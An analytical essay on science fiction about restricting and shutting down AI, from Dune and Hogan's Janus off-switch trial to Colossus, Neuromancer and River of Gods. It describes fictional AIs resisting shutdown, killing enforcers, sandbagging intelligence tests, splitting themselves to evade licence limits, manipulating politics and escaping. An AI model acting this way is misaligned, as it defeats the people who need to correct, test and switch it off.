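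An attitude is harder to get rid of than a computer. Herbert describes one of his later officials as a man whose gods are "Routine and Records". The man repeats the Jihad's teachings, surrounds himself with Mentats and filing systems, and breaks no law, but in everything he does he prefers statistics to individuals. If Leto is right that the Jihad was aimed at an attitude as well as at machines, it failed to eliminate the attitude.

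These two readings fit together, because a machine's owner can control only people who rely on it, but they suggest different remedies. If the trouble was that a few people owned the machines, the rebels could have shared them out. Herbert seems to have had some sympathy with this, since he later co-wrote *Without Me You're Nothing*, a guide to home computers for ordinary people. It includes the remark that "it is not our tools that are at fault", but how people use them and what they believe about them. If the trouble was dependence, sharing out the machines would have made it worse, and training people to think for themselves was a sensible response. The empire in *Dune* has trained at least an elite to do this, but it has also concentrated ownership of the most important resources even further.

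In the third reading, the Jihad was a war against robots. Herbert's son Brian and the novelist Kevin J. Anderson told this version in a prequel trilogy that began with *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* in 2002. Ambitious humans called the Titans conquer a civilisation that has let machines run everything. In the opening text, which the bookseller Powell's carries, the Titans' general, Agamemnon, has his brain put in a canister that he can plug into different mechanical bodies. The other Titans do the same as they age. After about a century, the Titans give too much power to an artificial intelligence called Omnius, which overthrows them and enslaves nearly all of humanity for nine hundred years. Looper similarly describes the Jihad as a war that began when AI came to control and harm people.

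*Dune notes* argues against this version. Nobody in Frank Herbert's novels mentions machines massacring people, and the reasons his characters give for the ban would be strange if that had happened. People under attack by killer robots wouldn't need a preacher to tell them to set their own guidelines. A rule that man may not be replaced would also be an odd response to a massacre, when a ban on independent machines would have been enough. The best evidence is Alia's wish for a compliant machine. She too has her ancestors' memories, so she would remember Omnius and could hardly think of machines as impossible to distrust.

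Some of this is an argument from silence, which is weak evidence because Herbert wrote so little about the Jihad. The glossary mentions conscious robots, but it only establishes that some existed and that the crusaders destroyed them. Nearly every other passage is about dependence, dignity or human masters. Writing about real computers in *Without Me You're Nothing*, Herbert said that the idea of computer intelligence winning out over people made good science fiction drama, "but it ain't gonna happen". He badly underestimated what computers would be able to do, but someone who believed this probably didn't have a robot uprising in mind.

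The prequels are also closer to Mohiam's account than their critics allow. The Titans are men with machines who enslave other people, just as she said, and Omnius comes later because the Titans delegate as carelessly as their victims did. This order of events is quite plausible, but it isn't in Frank Herbert's novels. Brian Herbert and Anderson have said that they worked partly from his notes, but *Dune notes* doubts that these contained Omnius. Willis McNelly, the scholar who edited *The Dune Encyclopedia*, recalled planning a Jihad novel with Frank Herbert, but Herbert died before they could write it and McNelly had no written notes from him.

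### Was the ban only a device?

Popular Science suggests that the ban was mainly a clever way for Herbert to avoid describing the AI of the distant future, so that he could write about power, gender and society.

Herbert's accounts of the book's origins support this. He told McNelly, according to The Augustry, that the first idea came from an article he meant to write about controlling sand dunes in Oregon. Elsewhere, in a passage O'Reilly quotes, he said that *Dune* began as a plan for a long novel about messiahs, because he thought superheroes were disastrous for humans. He didn't mention computers in either account. A hero like Paul would also be much less impressive if his enemies had a machine that could predict his next move. The story also works without the ban, which the director Denis Villeneuve has largely left out of his films. He told *Time*, in remarks Looper repeats, that somebody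 could make an entire *Dune* adaptation about it.

But if Herbert had only wanted computers out of the story, one sentence about the ban would have been enough. He returned to the Jihad in the later novels, changed his explanation of it, and worked out who would try to evade it and how. Around the same time as *Dune*, he was also writing *Destination: Void*, a novel about building an artificial mind, so he wasn't avoiding the subject. The ban probably began as a convenience and became a theme once he had to decide who would do the computers' work.

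That question is useful even if Herbert included the ban for convenience. His answers about spice and human computers are fantasy, but people in any society that bans a useful machine will still want its work done. Somebody will do that work, and will gain power or suffer as a result.

### The Focused

In Vinge's *A Deepness in the Sky*, the people who replace computers suffer for it. Nobody has banned AI in the Slow Zone, where the novel takes place, but thousands of years of attempts to build good AI have failed, so the Emergents rely on slaves called the Focused. They infect the slaves with a brain disease called mindrot and use magnetic equipment to make it release chemicals in particular parts of their brains. The Focused hardly care about anything outside their speciality, even food and washing.

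The Emergents ambush a fleet of traders, the Qeng Ho, near a planet of intelligent spider-like aliens, and Focus many of the survivors. One of them, the linguist Trixia Bonsol, works on the aliens' language day and night. She translates it brilliantly but barely notices Ezr Vinh, the young trader who loves her. Other Focused people watch the captives for signs of rebellion, or write and check software. The managers treat them as components, and they are commonly called "zipheads". Sometimes the disease gets out of control and destroys the brain it was supposed to improve.

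A Mentat at least has a salary and a life outside work, but may not be free to leave, because an employer who depends on a particular person's mind has a strong motive to keep that person. When the Harkonnens capture Hawat, they secretly give him a slow poison that Piter invented and put the antidote in his food, so that he will die if he stops working for them. The Tleilaxu go further. The "tanks" in which they grow new bodies and eventually artificial spice turn out, in the last of Herbert's novels, to be women.

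A computer with no feelings would harm nobody by doing Trixia's job. Bans that consider only what machines might do to people miss this, which is their main weakness. Whether the substitute is worse than the machine depends on how dangerous the machine would have been, and an AI that killed everyone would be worse than the Emergents. But the ban's supporters ought to count the harm to the Focused, and to anyone else a society forces to do a machine's work.

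The Focused don't even make perfectly obedient machines, because they are obsessed with their work and not with the Emergents who own them. The translators care about the aliens more than anything else, and they end up secretly helping the aliens against the Emergents.

Focus also tempts good people. Pham Nuwen, who lives among the traders in disguise, has spent centuries wishing for an empire that could stop human civilisations from collapsing, as they always do in the Slow Zone. He sees that Focus would give him the administrators he needs, and for much of the novel he plans to overthrow the Emergents and keep their slaves. He changes his mind when he understands that the empire would always need more slaves.

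## Isolation and the off switch: Herbert, Hogan and Jones

The characters in Frank Herbert's *Destination: Void* work hard to build the kind of mind that the holy war in *Dune* wiped out. The novel appeared in *Galaxy* magazine in 1965 as "Do I Wake or Dream?" and as a book in 1966, and Herbert revised it in 1978. The planners in the story still want an artificial mind but expect it to be dangerous, because the last one was, so they send people to build it very far from home.

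### A mind made in the void

Scientists in *Destination: Void* have made an artificial consciousness only once, on an island in Puget Sound. The site sent the message "Rogue consciousness!", slaughter followed, and the island vanished. The project's planners then moved the work to the Moon, and later to a series of starships, each with a small crew of clones and thousands more in hibernation. The planners have raised the clones in isolation to believe they will settle a planet of Tau Ceti, which in fact has no habitable planet.

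A living human brain without a body, called an Organic Mental Core, runs each ship. On the seventh ship, two of these brains become catatonic, and a third goes mad and kills three of the crew. If the survivors turn back, their superiors will order them to destroy the ship. To keep going, they must build a conscious machine to replace the brains. The planners arranged all this because they hope a desperate crew will succeed at a task that people working in comfort could not manage.

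The confinement has several layers. The crew's ignorance of the voyage's real purpose stops them from refusing the job. Raja Flattery, the ship's chaplain and psychiatrist, knows that purpose and can watch the others. If the new mind overcomes the crew, somebody may still be able to destroy the ship by a hidden means, and if that fails, the ship's distance protects Earth.

None of this keeps people in control. The crew succeed in making the machine conscious, and it gains power over space and time. Distance can't isolate it, because it takes the ship to Tau Ceti in an instant. It then tells the crew to decide how they will worship it.

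The plan was weak even before the machine could do magic. The ending alone is poor evidence of this, since a machine that can do magic will defeat any safeguard. But the crew need the machine to run the ship, so anyone who destroys it also kills the crew and the thousands of sleepers. Flattery would have to destroy it just when the project had finally worked, before he knew how the machine would behave, because once he knew, it might be able to stop him. Six earlier ships had failed, so nobody had tried the safeguards on a mind that fully worked.

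The planners also want the conscious machine to be both safe and useful, but these aims conflict. If it stays in the void forever, it is safe for Earth but of no use to it. To benefit, the planners must bring it home or at least learn from it, and then, like Vinge's jailers, they have to decide how much of its advice to take. The clones are the most thoroughly confined people, though they have done nothing wrong.

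### Hogan's question

James P. Hogan, an English engineer who had worked for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, published *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* in 1979. His collection *Cyber Rogues* (2015) reprints it. The novel opens with a computer carrying out a demolition job on the Moon in a way that nearly kills people. A reader's review on LibraryThing describes the machine's solution as logical but not reasonable. Presumably its instructions didn't mention keeping people nearby safe, because a human engineer would have done that without being told.

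TITAN, the computer network that manages most of civilisation, has brought peace and plenty but has no common sense. Raymond Dyer, a computer scientist, leads a team trying to give it some. Their program, FISE, learns by guiding a simulated man called Hector through household tasks such as frying an egg. A more intelligent TITAN would probably make fewer blunders like the one on the Moon. But it might also develop aims of its own, and officials want to know whether people could still turn it off if it did.

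Dyer suggests finding out on a space colony that is still under construction. In a chapter that Baen Books has put online, his superior, Hoestler, objects, reasonably, that they could install an advanced system there and wait years without it developing a drive to survive, and this wouldn't prove that TITAN never would. Besides, the officials already assume that it would, and they need to know what such a machine could do. Dyer replies that they should build the drive in from the start and then attack the machine.

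This makes the trial much more informative than a safety test that waits for trouble, which mostly measures how rare trouble is. Dyer's trial measures whether people could cope once trouble had come. The officials agree in advance to accept the risk of letting TITAN grow if nothing the machine does can prevent people from deactivating it, but not if it devises an "unpullable plug".

### How to make a computer worry

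The colony, renamed Janus, is a wheel about a mile and a half across, according to a briefing in the Baen Books text. It has towns and factories, and its people are mostly soldiers. The planners name its computer system Spartacus, after the leader of a Roman slave revolt.

Nobody can explain to Spartacus that it is vulnerable, so the team has to demonstrate this by switching part of it off. They then have to switch that part on again, because a machine that is off can't draw conclusions. They expect that after enough repetitions it will start experimenting with ways to stop the interruptions, like a dog with an itch. A LibraryThing reviewer points out that such a machine could threaten people without knowing that they exist. It would only need to discover that some action, perhaps a disastrous one, stopped the interruptions.

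Kim, one of Dyer's colleagues, tests the idea on Earth first. In Chapter Seventeen of the Baen Books edition, she gives a computer two sets of tasks and labels one high priority, but also gives it an instinct to do the other set. Each time the computer passes over a low-priority task that needs attention, the instinct grows stronger. After twenty hours the computer has reversed its priorities. Dyer types a command to abandon what it is doing and return to its main task, but the computer ignores the command.

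Kim is frightened by what she has made. She asks why they are creating an enemy and then making bombs for it to throw at them. Then she makes light of her worries, turns the computer off at the console and remarks on how easy it is. It is easy because the computer has no means of resisting. Still uneasy, she says that if machines ever replace people, people will be the first species to have knowingly created their successor. Butler had used nearly the same words in 1863. Dyer answers that they can't know whether machines will replace people unless they try to find out.

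The team's chief sceptic, Frank Wescott, thinks it will be just as easy on Janus. He says that if the main power runs through a manual switch, no machine can stop people from using it, and nobody needs a private world and an army to prove that. Dyer keeps him on the team because people who all agree tend to confirm one another's prejudices.

Another engineer, Fred Hayes, answers Wescott with a demonstration, which is also in the Baen Books text. A computer on one bench runs a small manufacturing machine on another, and Hayes invites his colleagues to stop it in any way they like. When one of them pulls out a component, a flying repair drone leaves its pigeonhole, fits a new one and returns. Wescott disconnects cables, throws one in the bin, lifts out the main motor and finally takes an axe to the wiring, but drones repair all the damage. He eventually succeeds by disabling the computer in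 charge, but in a network the size of TITAN another computer would have taken over.

Hayes has shown that an off switch works only if the machine can't send something to turn itself back on. One could fairly object that he made the test unfair by supplying the drones. Dyer replies that the drones stand for whatever future machines will control. People will want automatic repairs for convenience, and a machine that can repair itself after an accident can also repair itself after an attempt to stop it.

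### The rules of the game

In another chapter from Baen Books, Melvin Krantz, who runs the project, explains the plan to a room of officers. Spartacus may protect itself in any way it chooses, and it wins if people can stop it only by methods they couldn't use on Earth. The planners expect the contest to go through several stages.

| What people do | What Spartacus might do | What the planners would conclude |
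|---|---|---|
| Cut the power to its main processors | Reroute the power | Not much, since they expect it to win this round |
| Break the supply at a single hand-operated station for each processor | Send drones to build a bypass | It has traced the problem to a place outside itself |
| Keep removing the bypasses | Keep rebuilding them, and nothing more | People win, because a few thousand of them can dismantle faster than drones can repair |
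| Fight their way to the stations | Block the way, or attack | People win if they get through |
| Shut down its entire power supply by hand | Prevent them | People have lost |

The last stage is possible because Hogan's planners gave Janus two power systems. One serves only Spartacus and the equipment it controls, and the other, a separate fusion plant, can keep the air and emergency services going. People can threaten to turn a machine off only if they can survive without it, and the crew in *Destination: Void* had no such backup.

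Past that point they no longer follow the rules. Ships waiting nearby will fire missiles at the dishes that collect solar energy for Spartacus. The ships will also fire automatically if they lose contact with Janus for any reason, so the machine can't prevent the attack by silencing the people inside. If the attack fails too, everyone is to leave.

Krantz assures the officers that the planners have taken every precaution. The officers take this to mean that the planners have covered everything they could think of and hope they haven't missed anything. Krantz considers it a remote possibility that Spartacus will ever see people as its adversaries.

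### Outcome

Spartacus forms the idea and fights back. A reviewer on LibraryThing found the planners strangely timid in their expectations and wondered whether they had ever read any science fiction. According to the review, the general in command leads a last assault at the end that saves lives but doesn't stop the machine. Spartacus then comes to recognise human beings as fellow intelligences, which puts off a nuclear explosion aboard the station. The reviewer sees a hint of this earlier in the novel, when the simulated Hector protects his dog.

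Nobody could use a nuclear explosion to turn off a machine that was running the Earth, so by their own rules people have lost and shouldn't expand TITAN. Yet the book ends with the promise of an even brighter future, because the trial also showed something the officials hadn't set out to test, that the machine no longer wanted to fight once it understood whom it was fighting.

The pleasant answer is much less reliable because it comes from a single machine, with particular drives, after a particular war. If one in three such machines would make peace, a single trial would still end happily a third of the time. The officials can't tell from what happens on Janus whether one in three would make peace or nearly all would, and they can hardly repeat the experiment until they know.

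The trial also can't show how likely TITAN is to develop a survival drive, since the team deliberately gave Spartacus one. Conditions on the station also differ from those on Earth in ways that could make the danger look greater or smaller than it is. The team attacked Spartacus repeatedly, which may have made it more hostile than TITAN would ever be. But Spartacus also faced thousands of armed people who were expecting trouble, on a station that Dyer's team had filled with overrides it didn't know about. A machine that managed the whole Earth would face mostly unarmed people who weren't watching it, and it could take its time.

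For that reason, a human victory on Janus would have proved less than the planners hoped. The humans' defeat is better evidence because it shows that a switch can fail even when people have prepared for years to use it.

Janus's distance from Earth was also supposed to protect the planet, but that was never certain either. Dark Horse's page for Yukinobu Hoshino's manga version of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* raises the possibility that Spartacus will take the fight to Earth.

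### *Colossus*

In *Colossus* (1966), by the former Royal Navy commander D. F. Jones, the government sets out to eliminate the kind of off switch that Hogan's planners tried to keep. The novel is about a computer that takes charge of the nuclear weapons of the United States of North America. Charles Forbin and his team have built it inside the Rocky Mountains, where nobody can interfere with it. The President is delighted to be free of the burden. He dismisses Forbin's doubts about giving a machine absolute military power and announces to the world that the handover is irreversible.

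This is less stupid than it sounds, because a nuclear deterrent is supposed to convince an enemy that nothing can prevent retaliation. If Forbin had a switch in his office, Soviet agents would try to reach it, and one of his senior mathematicians, Jack Fisher, is a Soviet spy. The government can be sure of keeping out spies only if it keeps out everyone, including Forbin. Isolation normally confines a machine, but here it keeps people out, so the protection against tampering also stops anyone from switching the machine off.

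The government could have kept a switch that several people in different places had to use together. A lone spy couldn't have worked it, though the deterrent would have been slightly less convincing. The President doesn't seem to have thought this necessary, because he took Colossus for an unemotional calculator that would do one job. The government gave up every limit on the machine's autonomy in military matters because it assumed the machine's capability was limited, though nobody had measured that capability.

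Colossus announces that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, called Guardian, and asks to talk to it. Forbin thinks the request fits Colossus's defensive mission, and both governments agree. The two machines begin with mathematics and are soon exchanging theories that no human scientist knows, too fast for anyone to follow. The leaders get scared and cut the connection.

People briefly have a working switch, but it controls only the link between Colossus and Guardian. The two machines demand that the link be restored. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas, and neither will shoot the missiles down until the link is working again. The leaders give in, but the explosions still kill thousands of people.

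An off switch on Colossus itself might have failed in the same way. Once a machine can destroy a city, people have to stop it before it can react, or be willing to lose the city. Forbin seems to understand this. He and Guardian's designer, Kupri, plan to disable the warheads gradually during routine maintenance, so that the machines can no longer threaten anyone. Disarming the machines before trying to shut them down is the right order, but they are already watching, and they have Kupri's own side kill him. Forbin can communicate with his colleagues only by pretending to have an affair with one of them, because cameras and microphones follow him everywhere else.

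Colossus eventually discovers the sabotage and, as punishment, destroys Los Angeles by detonating one of the altered warheads in its silo. It tells Forbin that people will come to respect and even love it. Forbin swears that this will never happen, but the novel's last word, "Never?", leaves open whether Colossus will win him over. Like Williamson's humanoids, it will be able to arrange the evidence.

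In the sequels, Martians immobilise Colossus because they want half of the Earth's oxygen, and taking it would kill nearly a quarter of humanity. The builders had sealed the computer so that no enemy could ever switch it off, but the seal kept out their own people and only the hostile Martians got past it.

### The Massachusetts Machine

The Strugatsky brothers' Massachusetts Machine is a rare case of an off switch that worked. According to TV Tropes, readers have to piece its story together from scattered details in *Far Rainbow* and *Beetle in the Anthill*. In the four minutes before the engineers stopped it, the machine seems to have improved so fast that it nearly became impossible for humans to understand.

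The engineers probably succeeded because the machine was so isolated. It had only just begun to run, so nobody's air supply or national defence depended on it, and it apparently had no missiles or repair drones. It would also never be easier to stop than in those four minutes. On Janus, by contrast, the experimenters gave up that advantage on purpose, since Spartacus had to learn about the switch before the contest could begin.

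Nobody knows what the Massachusetts Machine would have done in its fifth minute. The engineers who turned it off may have prevented a catastrophe or stopped something harmless, and the people of the Noon Universe have chosen not to find out. Those who know the story talk about it with dread, which restrains people as a general law would.

The planners in *Destination: Void* had a much worse fright, with a whole island gone, and responded by looking for somewhere safer to try again. One likely reason for the difference is that the Strugatskys' Earth has little to gain from another attempt. Communism has triumphed there and everyone has more than enough of everything, so no company or army needs a cleverer machine to beat a rival. Vinge's argument that somebody will always break a ban to gain an advantage doesn't apply there, though it would apply strongly to the two governments in *Colossus*.

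Fear is also a vague rule. A law can specify how intelligent a computer may be, but an engineer who is only frightened of the Massachusetts Machine has to guess how closely a computer can safely resemble it. An engineer who has never heard the story has no reason to be frightened.

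## Neuromancer and River of Gods: licences, ceilings and police

A law that caps the intelligence of machines needs inspectors to measure that intelligence and police to deal with offenders. William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) and Ian McDonald's *River of Gods* (2004) both imagine such a law. The governments in these novels find AIs far too useful to give up, so they tolerate the weaker ones and destroy any that become too clever. Some machines exceed the limit in both books, though in different ways.

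### The Turing police

Case, the main character of *Neuromancer*, is a hacker who connects his brain directly to cyberspace, a shared picture of the world's computer networks. A former soldier called Armitage hires him for a burglary, and Case discovers that Armitage takes orders from an AI named Wintermute. Case learns much of what he knows about AIs from the Dixie Flatline, a recording of his dead teacher's mind.

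Every AI has a number with the Turing Registry, an international authority named after the British computing pioneer Alan Turing. Wintermute also has limited Swiss citizenship, but a family company, Tessier-Ashpool, owns its original software and the computer in Berne that it runs on. The Flatline finds this very funny and compares it to owning somebody's brain while their thoughts have Swiss citizenship.

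In *Neuromancer*, some AIs are barely smarter than dogs, and the smartest are as smart as the Turing police allow. An AI may work hard and earn time for its own projects, but the Turing police will wipe it as soon as it starts looking for ways to make itself smarter. The Flatline says every AI has "an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead" for this purpose.

These are mostly capability limits, though the Flatline says people really worry about autonomy. Turing seems to assume that a machine of modest intelligence can't do much harm on its own initiative. The shotgun avoids the President's mistake in *Colossus*, where nobody could reach the machine to turn it off. But somebody has to decide to fire it, and the Flatline points out how hard it is to tell a decision by Tessier-Ashpool from one that its AI has made alone. When Wintermute moves money or hires a contractor, it looks like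 ordinary company business.

### One mind in two halves

Marie-France Tessier, a founder of the family, commissioned two AIs. Wintermute, in Berne, plans and makes decisions. Neuromancer, in Rio de Janeiro, has its own personality and can preserve the personalities of the dead. Each is legal, but together they would make a mind far above what Turing allows. Marie-France hoped that the AIs would take over the company's decisions and that her family would live on as parts of a single immortal organism. Her husband hated the idea and killed her. By then she had apparently given Wintermute a built-in compulsion to join with Neuromancer.

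Bank customers sometimes use the same trick, splitting a large cash deposit into several small ones so that each stays below the amount a bank must report. American law makes it a crime to split a deposit for that purpose. Turing could have assessed all of one family's AIs together, but it seems to have looked at them one at a time.

Wintermute can't complete the merger alone, because somebody has to speak a password to a terminal in Villa Straylight, the family's home on the orbital resort Freeside. Wintermute's hardware prevents it from knowing the password, so it couldn't take the word in even if Case told it. This built-in rule is unusually strict and never fails, but Wintermute gets around it by hiring people who aren't bound by it.

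Wintermute starts with Colonel Corto, a soldier whose mind collapsed after a disastrous mission, and builds the personality of Armitage on what is left. Armitage recruits Case, a mercenary called Molly and an illusionist called Riviera. He pays surgeons to repair Case's damaged nerves, and has them leave a slow poison that will cripple him again if he doesn't finish the job. The team obtains a Chinese military program that can break through Neuromancer's defences. In Asimov's *The Naked Sun*, a murderer splits a crime between robots so that none of them understands it. Wintermute divides its plan among people in much the same way, and they take a long time to work out whom they are working for and why.

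In Neuromancer, it is a crime for a person to help augment an AI. Three Turing agents arrest Case on Freeside and tell him that their treaties give them a lot of flexibility, and that they create more when they need it. One of them, Michèle, tells him that he has no care for his own species. She says that people dreamed for thousands of years of making pacts with demons, and "only now are such things possible".

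Her legal authority is impressive, but she is exercising it in a resort full of machines that Wintermute can take over. Wintermute uses the resort's equipment, including a gardening robot, to kill all three agents before they can take Case away. They might have done better to start with the shotgun in Berne instead of the hired help, although they would presumably have needed a lot of evidence to destroy an AI that belonged to a rich company and had a form of Swiss citizenship.

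With the agents dead, nobody stops the burglary. Molly and Case press Lady 3Jane, the only member of the family who is awake, into saying the password while the Chinese program runs, and the two AIs merge.

### What the merged mind wants

One of the new mind's first acts is to alter the Turing Registry's files and erase the evidence of the crime. It pays Case and Molly, and the poison leaves Case's blood.

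When it later contacts Case, he asks whether it is running the world now, and it says that things aren't different. It has become the whole of the matrix, the network Case works in. It is interested in others of its own kind and has already found one, in old recordings of transmissions from the Alpha Centauri system that nobody had known how to recognise. It shows no wish to rule, punish or improve people, and Case goes back to hacking.

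This is a mild outcome after Michèle's talk of demons, but it doesn't show that she was wrong to try to prevent it. Wintermute killed Armitage when he was no longer useful and the three agents when they got in its way. The merged mind controls the network everyone depends on, and people have only its word about its intentions. In the last pages Case also glimpses a copy of himself in cyberspace, made without his permission, which suggests that the mind may do as it likes with people even if it isn't hostile to them.

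### The Hamilton Acts

*River of Gods* takes place in 2047, a hundred years after India's independence. India has broken up into rival states. Bharat, with its capital at Varanasi, is close to war with Awadh, which has built a dam upstream during a three-year drought. AIs, spelled "aeais" in the novel, work everywhere from offices to soap operas.

The fullest study of the novel's machines is by Solarewicz (2015), in *The Stuff That Dreams Are Made of*. He describes the Hamilton Acts as American legislation that other countries follow to stay on good terms with the United States. In a BookPage review, Grant calls the ban a United Nations decree, made because the American government feared that AIs above a certain level would outstrip their makers and perhaps destroy humanity. Either way, the law stems from American fear, and much of its enforcement happens in other countries.

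The Acts grade machines by "generation", with decimals for the steps in between. The descriptions below come from Solarewicz, except the one for generation 2.8, which comes from Vector (2006), the journal of the British Science Fiction Association.

| Generation | What such a machine is like |
|---|---|
| 1 | As intelligent and self-aware as an animal such as a monkey |
| 2.5 | Generally impossible to tell from a person |
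| 2.8 | Impossible to tell from a person 95% of the time |
| 3 | Many times more intelligent than a person, fully conscious and able to upgrade itself |

Readers disagree about where the legal ceiling is. Solarewicz puts it at 2.0, Vector gives 2.8 for Awadh, and Shenoy (2016), in *What'll India look like in 2047?*, says the law bars machines above Level 3. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness, and some from differences between the states.

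A ceiling at 2.8 would be hard to apply even if everyone agreed on it. If a machine passes for human about 95% of the time, an inspector would need roughly 1,800 test conversations to measure that rate to within one percentage point at the usual level of statistical confidence. The machine would also have to do its best in all of them. One of the soap opera's AI actors tells a journalist that any machine able to pass the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass as a person, is also "smart enough to know to fail it". Inspectors can't test a clever AI the way they test a crane's strength, because the AI can hide its ability and has good reason to.

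### Refuge in Bharat

Bharat's "Krishna Cops" hunt illegal AIs. According to Solarewicz, the government mostly regards them as necessary to appease the Americans, and its own rules are much looser. Bharat's data havens therefore attract machines outlawed elsewhere.

McDonald shows the stricter approach in two related stories, which Vector reviewed together. "The Djinn's Wife" follows Esha, a dancer who marries an AI diplomat called A. J. Rao. "The Little Goddess" follows a girl worshipped as a living goddess until puberty. Both stories lead up to Awadh signing the Hamilton Acts and outlawing every AI above 2.8. Rao becomes a rogue as soon as the law takes effect, and the former goddess becomes a fugitive.

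Rao is now illegal because Awadh changed its legal limit, though he hasn't changed and the government hasn't caught him doing anything wrong. This gives machines like him a strong reason to hide or to leave for neighbouring Bharat. So when one state tightens its law, illegal AIs may end up concentrated in whichever state watches them least.

### Machines that nobody built

The Turing police had a list of AIs and knew who owned them, but the most powerful machines in *River of Gods* have no designer to list. One of them, Brahma, developed out of the international stock markets. Traders had used simple AIs to buy and sell for decades, and the programs grew more complex as the deals did, until the whole system became a mind.

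Another grew out of *Town & Country*, India's most popular soap opera. AI actors play the characters, and because viewers also want gossip about the stars, the producers run a second drama about the actors' private lives, scripted without the actors' knowledge. Solarewicz notes that neither the producers nor the reader can tell whether one leading actor is conscious or is only following the second script. If he is conscious, he is illegal, and the producers would lose him if they found out.

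A licensing system depends on somebody applying for a licence, and nobody applied for one for Brahma because no one had set out to make a mind. To cover Brahma, the Hamilton Acts would have needed to limit how large and complicated a trading network could become, and the banks would surely have fought such a rule.

### The envoy

Mr Nandha, one of the ten main characters in River of Gods, is a Krishna Cop in Varanasi whose job is to "excommunicate" rogue AIs. Irenees, a peace-studies website, attributes that word to the Ministry he works for. He carries a gun that can bring down both people and machines. He also uses his own AIs, named after gods such as Ganesha, Kali and Indra, which Shenoy describes as more powerful than the ones he catches. The anti-machinists in Erewhon also used the best machines available to win their war against machines.

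To excommunicate an illegal AI, the police trace it, cut it off from the network so that it can't escape, and then destroy it. Cutting it off matters most, because an AI that has already copied itself to another server survives the destruction of the original. As a last resort, an AI can move into a body, but then it can die like anyone else.

The Generation Three AIs take that risk on purpose. They send an envoy, a young woman called Aj who is part human and part AI, to find out what being human is like and possibly to negotiate. Aj doesn't know this and believes she is looking for her parents. Thomas Lull, an American AI scientist who has been hiding in a village in southern India, goes with her to protect her. Aj can see into strangers' pasts and futures, and she stops an army of robots by raising her hand.

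Nandha is meanwhile pursuing a rogue Generation Three. Aj has come to talk, but the Hamilton Acts make no exception for that. Under them she is an illegal machine like any other, and the Krishna Cops kill her.

The surviving AIs give up on reaching an understanding with people and leave for another universe. Their escape involves Ray Power, an Indian energy company that has been trying to draw energy from other universes. Brahma has offered the company's new head a hundred million dollars. Wintermute also pays people to help free it.

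The law has achieved its purpose, since the superhuman machines are gone, but people have also lost whatever they might have learned from them. A message from the other universe contains a photograph of two of the human characters, which shows that the AIs still remember humanity. One of the Americans who receive it concludes that people are now the machines' creation myth.

### Were the machines dangerous?

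Solarewicz argues that the Acts rest on a misunderstanding. The Americans who wrote them imagine AIs as hostile gods with human vices, but the Generation Threes never lived in bodies and feel no anger, vengefulness or lust for power. They mainly want to survive and to have a place of their own. On this reading, the West treats them as dangerous objects, while Indian culture, with its many gods, has a place for them. Solarewicz also criticises McDonald for setting the story in India but leaving moral authority in the West, since the people who understand the AIs best, and whom the novel treats as their rightful gods, are two American scientists.

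That criticism seems fair, but the reassurance about the machines is less convincing. Solarewicz himself says that the soap-opera AI manipulates people with stories and introduces artificial politicians to change its legal status. N. K. Jivanjee, the religious leader who is trying to bring down Bharat's government, is one of its characters. By the end the prime minister is dead and mobs are attacking Muslims and people who have changed sex. An AI can cause this without hating anyone if it cares more about its own safety than about the people in its way, which is roughly what the American lawmakers feared.

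The police in turn help make the machines so secretive. An AI that expects excommunication if it reveals itself can't openly ask for a change in the law, so it invents a politician. Bharat has nowhere for such a machine to register and no official who can promise it safety while it negotiates. Such an offer would be risky, but it might let the government know whom it is dealing with.

### Two police forces compared

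The Turing agents and the Krishna Cops have a harder job than the machine hunters in Iain M. Banks's *The Algebraist*, whose society bans every AI. They have to leave thousands of useful machines alone and find the few that are over the limit or trying to exceed it. Turing watches for attempts to become smarter, whereas the Hamilton Acts cap how intelligent a machine can be. An attempt is easier to hide behind a company and a machine's level is easier to fake in a test, so an inspector would probably want to check both, along with things that are harder to disguise, such as how much computing equipment the machine uses and who pays for it.

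Turing has the better arrangement for jurisdiction. Its agents can arrest a man in orbit for helping a computer in Switzerland, while the Krishna Cops serve separate governments, so a machine that one state outlaws can flee to another. But everyone then depends on the competence of a single police force, and Turing sent only three people to Freeside.

Neither law gives a company much reason to cooperate. Under Doctorow's state monopoly, there was at least only one manufacturer to watch. In these novels, any company that can afford an AI profits from having one as clever as the law allows, and loses a valuable asset if it reports that the machine has become too clever. Tessier-Ashpool is unusual because Marie-France wanted immortality more than profit. The producers of *Town & Country* are more typical, since they gain viewers by making their actors more lifelike and would gain nothing by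 checking how lifelike the actors have become. A government could change this by compensating owners who report a machine early and punishing those who ignore the signs, though it would still have to prove what they knew.

The enforcers have hardly any doubts. Michèle thinks she is defending her species. Nandha has more reason to doubt, since he works all day with AIs named after gods and his marriage is failing, but according to Strange Horizons he concentrates harder on his duties as his private life gets worse. The reviewer calls him "the non-believer" in a world full of the divine, who sees the AIs he hunts only as a threat.

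Nandha's certainty is useful because a clever machine could easily persuade an officer who stopped to wonder about its inner life, and Wintermute is very good at persuading people. But someone in the system needs to be able to ask whether a particular machine is dangerous before it is destroyed, and neither Nandha nor his Ministry asks. A judge could ask this without having to chase anyone, and would be harder for the machine to reach.

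### Who gets the prize?

If Vinge was right to argue in 1993 that a ban only gives the advantage to a rival, we would expect both laws to fail. He thought work towards superhuman machines would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it.

This is partly right in *River of Gods*, where competition between traders produces Brahma without anyone breaking the law or even wanting a superhuman mind. Besides the deliberate construction of an AI, Vinge had listed this possibility, that a large network might "wake up", and he thought the event might surprise even the researchers involved. Bharat's loose rules also attract machines that stricter states drive out.

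But Awadh signs the Acts, although its enemy next door hasn't put the same restrictions into practice. Solarewicz notes that the Indian states are competing for American favour as well as for water. A powerful country can therefore reward a weaker one for giving up an advantage, which Vinge's argument doesn't account for. This works only as long as the rewards continue, and it gives the weaker country a motive to comply on paper and do as little as possible in practice, as Bharat does.

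*Neuromancer* fits the argument less well. No rival company or country is racing Tessier-Ashpool to build a superhuman mind. Marie-France is long dead, most of her family are frozen, and the one who says the password gains nothing commercially. Wintermute pushes for the superhuman mind because Marie-France gave it a compulsion to do so.

Nobody gains control of the forbidden mind in either novel. In *Neuromancer* the merged AI belongs to itself, and in *River of Gods* the Generation Threes leave. Both endings fit Vinge's view that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. That view causes some trouble for his own argument, because if the winner of the race can't control what it has built, winning isn't worth much, and governments that understood this would have less reason to race.

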